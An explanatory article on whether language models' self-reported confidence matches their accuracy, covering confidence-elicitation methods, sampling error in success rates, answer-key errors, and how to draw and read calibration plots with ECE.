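# Whether language models' self-reported confidence matches their accuracy, and how to read calibration plots on new kinds of questions

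## What it means for a model's confidence to match its accuracy

A language model is a program that produces text one fragment at a time by predicting what comes next. It nearly always answers a factual question, and its wrong answers read as fluently as its right ones. It can also produce a number from 0 to 1 for the probability that its answer is correct, called its *confidence*. The basic test of whether to rely on that number is to count how often the answers given at each level of confidence are correct.

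Suppose a model answers 100 questions and attaches a confidence of 0.8 to each answer. If about 80 answers are right, its confidence matches its accuracy. The model is *overconfident* if only 60 are right and *underconfident* if 95 are. The count also varies by chance. A model with a long-run success rate of 80% will usually get between 72 and 88 right, so a count of 77 is no evidence of overconfidence.

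Real models use many confidence values, and the match has to hold at each of them. *Calibration* is the name for this agreement. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, write the condition in the usual way:

P(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p.

The formula means that, of all the answers given with confidence p, a fraction p are correct. It describes groups of answers, so a single answer given with confidence 0.8 can be right or wrong without refuting the 0.8. The probability on the left is an average over questions from some source, such as a trivia collection or a maths exam, and Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) stress in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that their definition depends on the choice of source. Replacing the trivia with the exam can change the left-hand side even if the model keeps using the same confidence numbers.

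### A calibrated model can still be useless

Two imaginary models each answer 1,000 questions and get 600 right. The first gives every answer a confidence of 0.6. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone find the 400 wrong answers. The second gives every right answer 0.3 and every wrong answer 0.2. It is terribly calibrated, since everything at 0.3 is right and everything at 0.2 is wrong, but anyone who notices the pattern can sort its answers without a mistake. Only the second model's confidence has *discrimination*, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever the numerical values.

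Confidence scores that are too high or too low are easier to fix than scores that don't separate right answers from wrong ones. If a model gives 0.3 to every right answer and 0.2 to every wrong one, a developer can use some graded examples to fit a formula that turns 0.3 into 1 and 0.2 into 0. This is called *recalibration*. If a model always outputs 0.6, no formula can separate its right answers from its wrong ones, because every answer would still get the same score.

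The most common summary of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and the fraction correct, but it doesn't measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) note in *Just Ask for Calibration* that a system that guesses at random between two options and reports 50% every time gets a perfect ECE. A milder version of this problem occurs in real models. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) tested small models from the open Qwen2.5 family on 842 questions, of which the models answered about 28% correctly. They compared the confidence that the models expressed in words, after recalibration, with the agreement among ten sampled answers. Worded confidence had the smaller ECE, 0.037 against 0.070, because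 it stayed close to the 28% average. In nine of the ten combinations of model and task, it never rose above 0.5. Choosing between the two by ECE alone would favor worded confidence, even though agreement among samples was twice as good at separating right answers from wrong ones.

### Where the numbers come from

At each step, a language model computes a probability for every possible next *token*, which is a word or a piece of one. To *sample* is to pick the next token at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can get different answers on different tries. Before the pick, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the *temperature* setting, and rescales the results to sum to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, a higher one brings them closer together, and a lower one spreads them further apart. For example, probabilities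 of 0.8 and 0.2 become about 0.67 and 0.33 at T = 2, and about 0.94 and 0.06 at T = 0.5. As T approaches 0, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1.

Developers first train a model to predict a huge body of text. The result is called a *base* or pretrained model. *Fine-tuning* trains it further on a smaller, chosen set of data. Chat assistants are base models fine-tuned to follow instructions, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the kinds of answers that human raters prefer.

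There are five main ways to get a confidence number from a language model. The simplest uses a multiple-choice prompt: *Which river runs through Baghdad? (A) the Euphrates (B) the Tigris (C) the Nile. Reply with one letter.* The probabilities the model assigns to the tokens A, B and C are its confidences in the three options, so it doesn't have to write anything.

Open-ended questions have no lettered options whose probabilities can be read as the model's confidence. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, got round this by asking the model a multiple-choice question about its own answer. The model first answers, and then receives a prompt along these lines: *Which river runs through Baghdad? Suggested answer: the Tigris. Is this suggestion (A) true or (B) false?* The probability the model gives to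 "true" is called *P(True)*. It tended to be near 50% when the prompt contained no worked examples, but was reasonably calibrated when it did. On short-answer tasks it improved further when the prompt also listed several other answers sampled from the model.

Kadavath and colleagues also estimated confidence before the model gives any answer. They added an output layer to the network and fine-tuned the whole model so that, given only a question (*Which river runs through Baghdad?*), the layer outputs *P(IK)*, the "probability that I know", which is the predicted chance that the model will answer correctly. For training data, they sampled 30 of the model's answers to each question and graded them. They also tried asking the model "With what confidence could you answer this question?", with replies from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. Early experiments showed no major gain from this, and they kept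 the extra layer. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) fine-tunes a language model to predict, from the question alone, whether a target model will answer correctly. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) leave the model unchanged and fit a linear formula to its internal activations just after it has read the question.

*Stated confidence* can be measured without access to the model's internals, so it is the natural choice for commercial chat models. A prompt might read: *Name the river that runs through Baghdad, then give the probability, from 0 to 1, that your answer is right.* Tian and colleagues tried this one-step prompt, a two-step version in which they requested the probability after the model answered, and versions in which they requested several guesses with a probability for each. On the chat models of 2023, stated confidence was typically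 better calibrated than the probabilities the researchers estimated by sampling, often with half the ECE.

We can also measure a model's confidence by how often it gives the same answer, rather than by what it reports. If we ask it *Which river runs through Baghdad?* ten times at temperature 1, and seven replies mean the Tigris and three the Euphrates, its confidence in the Tigris is 0.7. Nakkiran and colleagues use a second language model to group the replies by meaning, so that "Tigris" and "It's the Tigris" count as one answer. The calculation doesn't use the correct answer, so a model that replies "the Euphrates" nine times in ten gets a confidence of 0.9 even though its success rate is at most 0.1.

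These measures of confidence can move in opposite directions on the same answers, so they don't all track one underlying quantity. *Not One Belief* (2026) scored several of them before and after a user tried to persuade the model. The ECE of stated confidence fell from 0.50 to 0.38, while the ECE of P(True) barely changed, from 0.22 to 0.20. For confidence based on the likelihood of the answer, ECE nearly doubled, from 0.23 to 0.41. A study using only one of these measures could have reported that calibration improved, stayed the same or got much worse.

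Models can report inconsistent confidence when asked for it in different ways. Ghosh and colleagues asked their models for confidence as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels, and as a choice between answering and passing, with 1 point for a right answer, minus 2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass. The rank correlations between the three formats ran from −0.07 to 0.25, where 1 would be full agreement. The number was 90 or higher in 13,121 of 15,000 replies, yet the model passed in about 27% of those cases. If a model has a 90% chance of being right, answering earns 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 points on average, compared with 0 for passing, so the number and the pass can't both reflect the same probability.

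### Before the answer or after it

Much of the disagreement comes from what each number conditions on, meaning the text that is already in place when the model produces it.

| Confidence number | What it conditions on | The question it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Probability on a lettered option | The question and the listed options | Which of these options is right? |
| P(True) | The question and one proposed answer | Is this answer right? |
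| P(IK) | The question alone | Will the model get this right? |
| Stated confidence, before answering | The question alone | Will the model get this right? |
| Stated confidence, after answering | The question, any written reasoning, and the answer | Is this answer right? |
| Agreement among repeated answers | The question alone, by way of many samples | How often does the model give this answer? |

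Finlay and colleagues use symbols to distinguish a model's confidence before answering from its confidence after answering. Let x be the question, z the model's written reasoning, y its answer, and c = 1 if the answer is correct. The first estimates P(c = 1 | x), and the second estimates P(c = 1 | x, z, y).

A model's confidence before answering and its confidence afterwards can differ on every answer and both be calibrated. For example, suppose a model gets a question right in 60% of attempts. Half of the attempts include a check of the working and succeed 90% of the time, while the rest succeed 30% of the time. The correct confidence is 0.6 before the attempt. Afterwards it is 0.9 if the attempt included a check and 0.3 if it didn't, which averages to 0.6. Only the confidence given afterwards can be used to distinguish good attempts at this question from bad ones. A fair test therefore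 compares confidence before answering with the share of many attempts that succeed, and confidence after answering with whether that particular answer is correct.

Confidence stated after answering is usually modestly better than confidence stated before. Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for a percentage twice: once on seeing the question, with an instruction not to solve it, and once on seeing the question together with the model's own answer. On trivia, the ECE hardly changed for either model, which makes sense because a one-line answer adds little information to the question. In mathematics, Claude's confidence before answering separated right from wrong answers no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.50 (AUROC is the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one). After answering, its AUROC was 0.79. But on logic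 puzzles Claude's ECE rose from 0.34 to 0.47, so seeing a finished solution can also make confidence worse. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), which covers more models, reports the same overall pattern of modest gains after answering, with the largest in mathematics.

The context that affects a model's confidence also includes who appears to have written the answer. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six open models identical answers, placed in either the model's turn or the user's. On average, P(True) was 0.16 higher and stated percentages were 0.18 higher when the answer was in the model's turn.

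### In-distribution and out-of-distribution

A question is *in-distribution* if it comes from the same source as the questions used to train or tune the confidence, and *out-of-distribution* if it doesn't. Those questions can cover a much narrower range than the model's full training data. If a developer trains a P(IK) layer on trivia, arithmetic is out-of-distribution for that layer, however much arithmetic was in the base model's pretraining data. Kadavath and colleagues ran this experiment and found that calibration suffered. For a recalibration formula, a question is out-of-distribution if it comes from a different source than the graded examples used to fit the formula.

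A stricter usage compares new data with everything in training. *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, points out that it is hard to say what a language model has not seen, because training corpora are so large. Comparing new data only with the data that shaped the confidence number avoids some of this difficulty, but it doesn't help much with a commercial model's stated confidence, because outsiders generally don't know which questions shaped it. A workable substitute is to treat a kind of question as familiar if somebody has checked the model's calibration on it, and as new otherwise.

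The distinction is also a matter of degree. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) mentions the view that training and test sets virtually always differ in distribution, and notes that the difference is often hard to measure in practice. Rough categories are still useful. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) separates new questions in the same domain, such as a second factual dataset, from questions in another domain, such as mathematics after training on facts. Confidence read from a model's internal activations carried over reasonably well to new questions in the same domain, but not consistently to other domains.

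The apparent size of a shift is a poor guide to how much it will matter. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), another survey, lists a change of language among the severe shifts, which can make a model's performance drop abruptly. Yet when Kale translated the test questions into Marathi, the calibration trends largely survived. Calibration was substantially worse on 201 questions that Marathi speakers had written about local events. For these two models, at least, missing knowledge harmed calibration more than a change of language did.

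### Lettered options and "none of the above"

The modern discussion starts from a 2022 study by Kadavath and colleagues, which tested base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) on a wide range of multiple-choice questions. The question sets included MMLU, which has exam-style questions in 57 subjects, and TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. The largest models were well calibrated when the options were lettered. Calibration improved with model size and with a few worked examples in the prompt, but it was worse when the model had to write out its chosen option in full. A letter is a single token, whereas a written answer can be worded in different ways, such as "the Tigris" and "the river Tigris", which split its probability.

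Nakkiran and colleagues offer an explanation for why training on text prediction produces calibration. Suppose a model puts 70% on its favourite answers and they are right only 60% of the time. Shifting some probability away from those answers would improve its predictions of the training text, and long training should already have made any improvement that simple. The argument requires the test questions to resemble a reasonably large part of the pretraining text, so it gives little reason to expect calibration on unusual questions. It also applies only to base models. RLHF pushes probability towards the preferred answer, and nothing in that process keeps probabilities matched to frequencies. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found worse calibration after instruction tuning when they tested six open models on MMLU. The base versions had an ECE between 0.04 and 0.10, while the instruction-tuned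 versions in chat format had an ECE between 0.11 and 0.42, although their accuracy was higher. This miscalibration may be simple to correct in some cases. Kadavath and colleagues largely corrected it in their own RLHF models on three evaluations by raising the temperature to 2.5.

The lettered format also helps the model because it only has to compare the listed options, and never has to judge whether any of them is right. Kadavath and colleagues tested this by replacing the last option with "none of the above", as in this example: *Which river runs through Baghdad? (A) the Euphrates (B) the Nile (C) none of the above.* Accuracy on MMLU fell sharply. Calibration for the replaced option became much worse because even the largest model chose "none of the above" too rarely, and putting 20 worked examples in the prompt did not help. The researchers acknowledge that the swap makes some questions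 ambiguous, but they judged it sensible for the vast majority of MMLU.

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, screened out unsuitable questions and repeated the test on 28 newer models. Accuracy dropped by 30 to 50% when "none of the above" was the right answer (for Gemini 1.5 Pro, from 90.1% to 60.3%) and stayed near its usual level when that option was wrong. The probability that GPT-4o-mini put on its chosen letter fell by about 0.03 on average, far too little to match a loss of accuracy that large. Accuracy fell least in mathematics, plausibly because a model can work out the number before looking for it among the options.

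Kadavath and colleagues then presented the options from multiple-choice questions one at a time and asked whether each was true or false. In this format the 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated again, apart from some overconfidence at the extremes. The same model's calibration had changed with how the options were presented, so a claim that a model is calibrated has to specify the format and the questions. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) similarly treats the validity of stated confidence as a joint property of the model, the way of asking and the task.

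## How a model's true success rate is estimated from repeated samples

To check the confidence a model gives before answering, a developer needs to know the model's chance of getting the question right. The developer can estimate that chance by sampling many answers to the question and calculating the fraction that are correct, called the *sampled success rate*. Kadavath and colleagues call this rate "ground truth P(IK)" and used it to train and test their P(IK) layer.

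### From 30 answers to a training label

The procedure has four steps:

1. Fix the prompt, including any instructions and worked examples.
2. Sample K answers, each starting from that same prompt.
3. Grade each answer as right or wrong against an answer key.
4. Divide the number of right answers by K.

Kadavath and colleagues sampled their 30 answers per question at temperature 1. For TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia questions, the prompt began with ten other questions and their answers. These examples mainly kept the replies in the expected format, which mattered because the grader compared strings of text. For GSM8k, a set of school maths word problems, both the ten examples and the sampled answers included worked reasoning.

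Suppose 20 of the 30 answers are right. The obvious training label for P(IK) is 20/30, or about 0.67. This is a *soft label*, meaning one that can lie between 0 and 1. The researchers found it more convenient to use yes/no labels, so they put 20 copies of the question marked "I know" and 10 copies marked "I don't know" into the training set. Training then minimizes a penalty of −log q for each "I know" copy and −log(1 − q) for each "I don't know" copy, where q is the layer's output. The total penalty for this question is

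−20 log q − 10 log(1 − q),

which is smallest at q = 20/30. A single soft label of 20/30, counted 30 times, gives exactly the same total. The two methods differ slightly in practice because the 30 copies can fall into different batches, the groups of examples that a program uses for each update. Kadavath and colleagues used batches of 7,680 examples and noticed that a larger batch than usual was important with such noisy labels.

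### The error for one question

If a model's true success rate on a question is p, the standard error of the sampled rate (the typical size of its chance error) is

√(p(1 − p)/K).

If a model's true success rate is p = 0.5 and we sample K = 30 answers, the standard error of its sampled rate is about 0.09. The model will usually get between 10 and 20 answers right, so its sampled rate can easily be about 0.35 or 0.65. Halving the standard error takes four times as many samples.

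The formula is misleading when the observed rate is used for p and is close to 0 or 1. If a model gets none of 30 samples right, the formula gives an error of zero. Yet a model with a true rate of 0.05 will fail all 30 times in about 21% of cases, so 30 failures don't show that a question is beyond the model. A few benchmarks, such as LifeEval, avoid sampling error by using questions whose probabilities are known in advance.

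### More samples or more questions

Chance errors on single questions partly cancel in an average over many questions, but the average has another source of error, which is the choice of questions. A different 200 trivia questions might have been easier. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that separates the two. For n independently chosen questions with K answers each,

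variance of the mean = [Var(p) + E(p(1 − p))/K] / n.

Var(p) measures how much the true success rate varies between questions. E(p(1 − p)) is the chance variation in a single answer, averaged over questions. Only the contribution of this chance variation to the variance of the observed success rates shrinks as K grows.

For example, take 200 questions with a mean success rate of 0.7 and Var(p) = 0.05. The average of p² is 0.05 + 0.7² = 0.54, so E(p(1 − p)) = 0.7 − 0.54 = 0.16. The standard error is the square root of the variance:

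| Answers per question (K) | Standard error for the wider pool of questions | Standard error for these 200 questions only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.032 | 0.028 |
| 5 | 0.020 | 0.013 |
| 30 | 0.017 | 0.005 |
| Unlimited | 0.016 | 0 |

The last column leaves out Var(p), so it is the right one for someone who cares only about those exact questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a driving test with a published list of questions. Anyone who wants to know how the model does on trivia in general needs the middle column, where going from 30 samples to infinitely many barely improves the estimate.

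If the total number of answers is fixed and new questions are free, one answer per question is always best for estimating the mean. With 6,000 answers, sampling 200 questions 30 times each gives a standard error of 0.017, while sampling 6,000 questions once each gives 0.006. Miller also warns against treating repeated answers as independent questions. With the 200 questions, that mistake would give a reported standard error of 0.006 instead of the true 0.017.

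New questions are rarely free, since somebody has to write and check them. The best number of answers per question is then

K = √( [E(p(1 − p)) / Var(p)] × [cost of a question / cost of an answer] ).

If a question costs 100 times as much as an answer, the trivia example above calls for about 18 answers per question. The best number depends heavily on the benchmark. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured the first ratio as 0.28 on a set of coding problems, compared with 3.2 in the trivia example. At 0.28, repeated answers become worthwhile once a problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as an answer, and a problem that costs 100 times as much calls for only about five answers.

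Sampling each question at least twice also distinguishes a model that always gets the same 70% of questions right from one that has a 70% chance of getting each question right. With only one right-or-wrong answer per question, both models have a mean of 0.7 and a total variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so their results look the same. The difference matters because confidence stated before answering should be near 0 or 1 for the first model and 0.7 on every question for the second.

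All of this assumes that the questions are independent, but many benchmarks contain groups of related questions. In DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times what the simple formula gives. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) reports a similar problem in GSM-Symbolic, a set of maths problems generated from templates. Results on problems from the same template were so strongly correlated (0.74) that going from five problems per template to ten would reduce the standard error by only about 2%. A test of confidence on a new subject is therefore more informative with questions from ten unrelated sources than with a hundred variations from one source.

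### What goes wrong with a yes/no cut-off

Researchers sometimes turn the sampled success rate into a yes/no label, saying that a model "knows" an answer if more than half of its samples are right. Kadavath and colleagues did this to compute AUROC and Brier scores for P(IK), though not to train it. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, so lower is better. The cut-off is reasonable for sorting questions into two groups, but it is a poor standard for judging probabilities.

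A perfect predictor would output 0.6 for questions with a true success rate of 0.6. If each question is sampled 30 times and labeled "yes" when at least 16 answers are right, about 82% of these questions get a "yes". A plot of confidence against labels would pair 0.6 with 0.82, so the perfect predictor would look underconfident. At a true rate of 0.4 it would look overconfident, because only about 10% of those questions get a "yes".

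Taking more samples makes this worse. With 300 samples, nearly every question with a true rate of 0.6 gets a "yes", because the sampled rate hardly ever falls to 0.5 or below. The cut-off changes the question from how often the model will be right to whether it will be right more than half the time, and 0.6 is a correct answer only to the first question.

Exaggerated predictions can even get a better Brier score here. On the questions with a true rate of 0.6, a predictor that outputs 0.6 averages 0.195 against the yes/no labels, while one that always outputs 1.0 averages 0.175 (lower is better). A low Brier score against such labels is therefore weak evidence that the probabilities are right.

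The cut-off is also somewhat arbitrary. Few GSM8k problems had a sampled rate above 0.5, so Kadavath and colleagues sometimes lowered the cut-off to 0.25 for that dataset. A model then counts as knowing how to solve a problem that it gets wrong 70% of the time. It is simpler to compare confidence with the sampled rate itself, or with the individual graded answers. In both cases, if a model reports 0.6 on questions it gets right 60% of the time, its confidence matches the average result.

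### What the rate depends on

A model's success rate depends on its settings, most clearly on temperature. Suppose a model puts probability 0.6 on the right answer and 0.4 on a wrong one. Its success rate is 0.6 at temperature 1 and approaches 1 as the temperature falls to 0. If the probabilities are swapped, the rate falls from 0.4 towards 0. These changes don't have to cancel out over a whole test. In Miller's example of a true/false test with success rates spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, the mean rises from 2/3 at temperature 1 to 3/4 at temperature 0.

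Lowering the temperature can shift noise from the sampling of answers to the choice of questions without reducing the total. The model gives nearly the same answer every time, but its success rates can move towards 0 and 1, which increases the variation between questions. Wang found this when comparing pairs of models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about short programs. At temperature 0.8, most of the noise came from sampling answers, while at 0.2 most came from the choice of questions, and the total was about the same.

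Rewording a multiple-choice prompt can have little effect on average accuracy. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), accuracy on the MMLU exam questions ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across prompt variants. This result doesn't cover larger changes, such as adding "none of the above", which made accuracy fall sharply in the experiments described earlier. The average can also stay stable while accuracy rises on some questions and falls on others.

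A model's success rate also depends on how much reasoning it is allowed to write. If a developer caps the length of the reply, an attempt that would have reached the right answer can be cut off and counted as a failure. A confidence number fitted to long attempts will then be too high for short ones, even on the same questions.

Access to tools can make a nearly impossible question easy. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the web page of a benchmark of 2,500 very hard academic questions, describes how the organizers looked for questions that a model answered correctly with web search but incorrectly without it. They checked these questions by hand and removed those with answers that were easy to find online. A model's success rate on a removed question is meaningful only if we specify whether the model could search the web.

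Finlay and colleagues use the success rate over a group of samples as a training reward. They describe it as an estimate of the current model's chance of success, which they distinguish from the question's intrinsic difficulty. A question about a local election may have a success rate of 0 for one model and 1 for another whose training data included the result. Further training can also change a model's success rate on the same question, so old rates may be the wrong standard for a new version of the model.

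### Lucky guesses

A model can have a high success rate on a question just by guessing. Kadavath and colleagues credit the AI researcher Owain Evans with the example "Name a composite integer between 1 and 100." A composite number is a whole number above 1 that is not prime. There are 74 of them in this range, so a model that picks numbers from it at random will be right 74% of the time (the paper rounds this to 0.75), even if it cannot tell composite numbers from primes.

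If a model asked for a composite number between 1 and 100 picks a number in that range at random, it succeeds 74% of the time, so a confidence of 0.74 would be perfectly calibrated. This doesn't mean there is a 74% chance that the model knows what a composite number is, although the name "probability that I know" suggests that reading. Asking for a *prime* in the same range would show that the model was guessing, because only 25 of the numbers are prime and its success rate would drop to 0.25. Guessing can also produce correct answers to multiple-choice questions, but less often, with a success rate of 0.25 when there are four options.

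### Graders and answer keys

Errors in grading can make the measured success rate too low or too high. A grader that compares strings may reject "the river Tigris" if the key lists only "Tigris". Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and a grader rejects one in ten right answers and accepts one in twenty wrong ones. The measured rate will be 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.73. Taking more samples will not correct this error, because the estimate will converge on 0.73 instead of the true rate of 0.8.

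A language model grader handles varied wording better, but the grades then depend on that model's judgment. For Humanity's Last Exam, Scale AI used OpenAI's o3-mini to compare each response with the answer key. Scale AI cautions that a different judge or prompt could change the results in borderline cases, such as when it is unclear how precise a numerical answer has to be.

The answer key can also be wrong, and Humanity's Last Exam is a well-documented case. In 2025 FutureHouse, a research organization that develops AI for science, used human reviewers and AI to check the exam's biology and chemistry questions against published literature. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, about 29% had incorrect or misleading answers. The exam's organizers had already run a bug bounty and removed the errors it found.

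The way the exam was built probably made this problem worse. A question generally reached human review only if several leading models failed it. A question with a wrong answer key passes that filter easily, because a model's correct answer is marked wrong. Reviewers then had only a few minutes per question and didn't have to fully verify the answer.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the organizers' own paper, gives a lower estimate than FutureHouse. Experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers overall, and with about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The 18% figure rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to flag a question, so part of the gap with FutureHouse depends on how much disagreement counts as an error. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 of the exam's physics questions and found 16 with a reference answer that was incorrect or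 physically impossible.

Errors in the answer key make a model look overconfident. If the key is wrong for 15% of the questions on a test, a model that is right 90% of the time and reports 90% confidence will match the key only about 77% of the time. The model can't adjust its confidence for these errors because it isn't given the key.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, measured the effect by correcting the exam. They confirmed 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 (in some cases only the answer's explanation), and left 689 marked as uncertain. On the text-only questions, the corrections raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 33% to 43% and lowered its calibration error from 45 to 36 on a scale from 0 to 100. On the subset with a revised question or answer, accuracy rose from 14% to 52% and calibration error fell from 63 to 28.

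Those gains may somewhat overstate the damage done by wrong answer keys. Zhai and colleagues treated disagreement between strong models and the key as one sign that a question needed review. Models also suggested some of the repairs, but human experts made the final decisions. This process is more likely to catch a wrong key that counted against the models than one that matched their answers. The calibration error on the revised questions was still 28, so wrong keys explain only part of the mismatch between GPT-5.2's confidence and its accuracy.

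## How to draw and read a calibration plot

A calibration plot compares the confidence given for each answer with whether the answer was right. The method comes from weather forecasting. In 1920 the forecaster Cleve Hallenbeck sorted 123 rain forecasts into ten bands by probability and counted how often it rained in each band. *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reproduces his table of results. It rained after 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40 and 49%, or 53% of the time, so those forecasts were slightly too low. A calibration plot shows a table like this as points on a chart.

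### Drawing the plot

Suppose a model answers 20 questions and gives a confidence for each answer. Drawing the plot takes four steps:

1. Sort the answers by confidence.
2. Divide the sorted list into groups, called bins.
3. For each bin, plot a point with the mean confidence as x and the fraction correct as y.
4. Draw the line y = x for comparison.

With invented data and five bins of four answers each, the result is:

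| Bin | Confidences (right answers in bold) | Mean confidence (x) | Fraction correct (y) | y − x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12, 0.25, **0.38**, 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.25 | −0.05 |
| 2 | 0.52, **0.58**, 0.63, **0.67** | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| 3 | **0.71**, 0.74, 0.77, **0.78** | 0.75 | 0.50 | −0.25 |
| 4 | **0.82**, **0.84**, 0.86, **0.88** | 0.85 | 0.75 | −0.10 |
| 5 | **0.92**, **0.94**, **0.96**, **0.98** | 0.95 | 1.00 | +0.05 |

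Four points lie below the line and one lies above it. Overall, the model's mean confidence is 0.69 and its accuracy is 0.60 (12 of 20 answers right), so it looks somewhat overconfident.

Each point's x value should be the mean confidence in its bin, not the middle of the bin's range. Kängsepp, Valk and Kull (2022), in *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View ...*, give the example of a bin from 0 to 0.1 with a mean prediction of 0.02 and an observed frequency of 0.08. The gap is 0.06, but plotting the point at the middle of the bin would make it look like 0.03.

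The table uses *equal-count* bins, which hold the same number of answers. The common alternative is *equal-width* bins, which cover equal ranges of confidence. With five equal-width bins, the same 20 answers give a different plot:

| Range of confidence | Answers | Mean confidence (x) | Fraction correct (y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 2 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 3 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
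| 0.6 to 0.8 | 6 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 8 | 0.90 | 0.88 |

The curve now goes up, down and up again. The bump at 0.32 comes from a single right answer in a bin of two. Equal-count binning avoids nearly empty bins, but where data is sparse, it puts quite different confidence values in the same bin. The lowest equal-count bin runs from 0.12 to 0.45.

The choice between equal-width and equal-count bins can change whether a model looks well calibrated. Xenopoulos, Rulff and colleagues (2022) plotted one model both ways in *Calibrate*. It looked well calibrated with equal-count bins but poorly calibrated between 0.5 and 0.9 with equal-width bins. The number of bins matters too. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) plotted 86 rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins and got three drastically different curves. Anyone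 plotting a few hundred answers should try several binnings and distrust any feature that appears in only one of them.

### Every option or only the top choice

For a multiple-choice question, the model gives a probability to every option, so a plot can include all the options or only the most probable one. Kadavath and colleagues plot all of them, right and wrong, in ten equal-count bins. Many other researchers plot only the most probable option. Kadavath and colleagues also use only that option when they calculate ECE, and they note that this gives a larger ECE than using all the options.

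ECEs from two papers are comparable only if both cover the same options, whether that is top choices or all options. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with four options each. It always gives its top choice a probability of 0.7 and each of the other three 0.1, and its top choice is right 60 times. A plot of top choices has one point, at (0.7, 0.6), and the ECE is 0.10. A plot of all options adds 300 probabilities of 0.1, of which 40 belong to right answers. These form a second point at (0.1, 0.13), close to the line, and the ECE over all 400 probabilities falls to 0.05, even though the model is the same.

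Plotting only the top choice can also hide errors. Suppose a model gives its top choice a probability of 0.7, its second choice 0.2, and the other two 0.05 each. If the top choice is right 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, a plot of top choices shows perfect calibration even though the second choice's probability is twice what it should be. Silva Filho and colleagues describe calibration of the top choice as a much weaker property than calibration of all the probabilities. But the top choice is the relevant one for deciding whether to rely on a model's answer.

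### What the shapes mean

A model is overconfident at every confidence level if all the points lie below the diagonal, and underconfident at every level if they all lie above it. It can help to measure the gap horizontally, as Silva Filho and colleagues recommend, because a developer can adjust the confidence but not the observed frequency of correct answers. For example, answers plotted at (0.9, 0.6) should have had a confidence of 0.6.

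A curve flatter than the line means that confidence is too extreme. For example, suppose the points are (0.2, 0.35), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.8, 0.65). From each point to the next, confidence rises by 0.3 but the success rate rises by only 0.15, so the slope is 0.5 instead of 1. The model is underconfident at 0.2 and overconfident at 0.8. A curve steeper than the line means that confidence stays too close to the middle. Silva Filho and colleagues call the whole flat curve "overconfident" and the whole steep curve "underconfident", even though each has points on both sides of the line, so the meaning of these terms depends on the author.

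The flat curve crosses the line at 0.5, and its errors cancel in the overall average. Mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.5, so comparing them would not reveal a problem. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024), a guidance paper, says that summary measures of calibration in general don't show when a model overestimates in one range and underestimates in another, while a plot makes this easy to see. For this reason, the paper treats a calibration plot with confidence intervals as the key tool.

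If the curve is horizontal, high-confidence answers are right no more often than low-confidence ones, so the confidence numbers don't help anyone choose which answers to check.

Many models give nearly all their answers a confidence of 0.9 or more. The rest of the plot is then empty or has points that each represent only a handful of answers, so readers also need to see the number of answers in each bin. For example, two models that each answer 1,000 questions could both have points at (0.3, 0.3) and (0.9, 0.6) but very different ECEs. If one gives 990 of its answers a confidence of 0.3, its ECE is 0.003. If the other gives 990 of its answers a confidence of 0.9, its ECE is 0.297. The counts are traditionally shown in a small bar chart under the plot, but drawing larger dots for fuller bins also works.

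Even a bin with many answers that lies exactly on the line can contain overconfident and underconfident answers that cancel out. The next section covers this problem.

### Turning the plot into numbers

For K bins, let nₖ be the number of answers in bin k, xₖ their mean confidence, yₖ the fraction correct, and N the total number of answers. Expected calibration error is

ECE = Σ (nₖ/N) × |yₖ − xₖ|.

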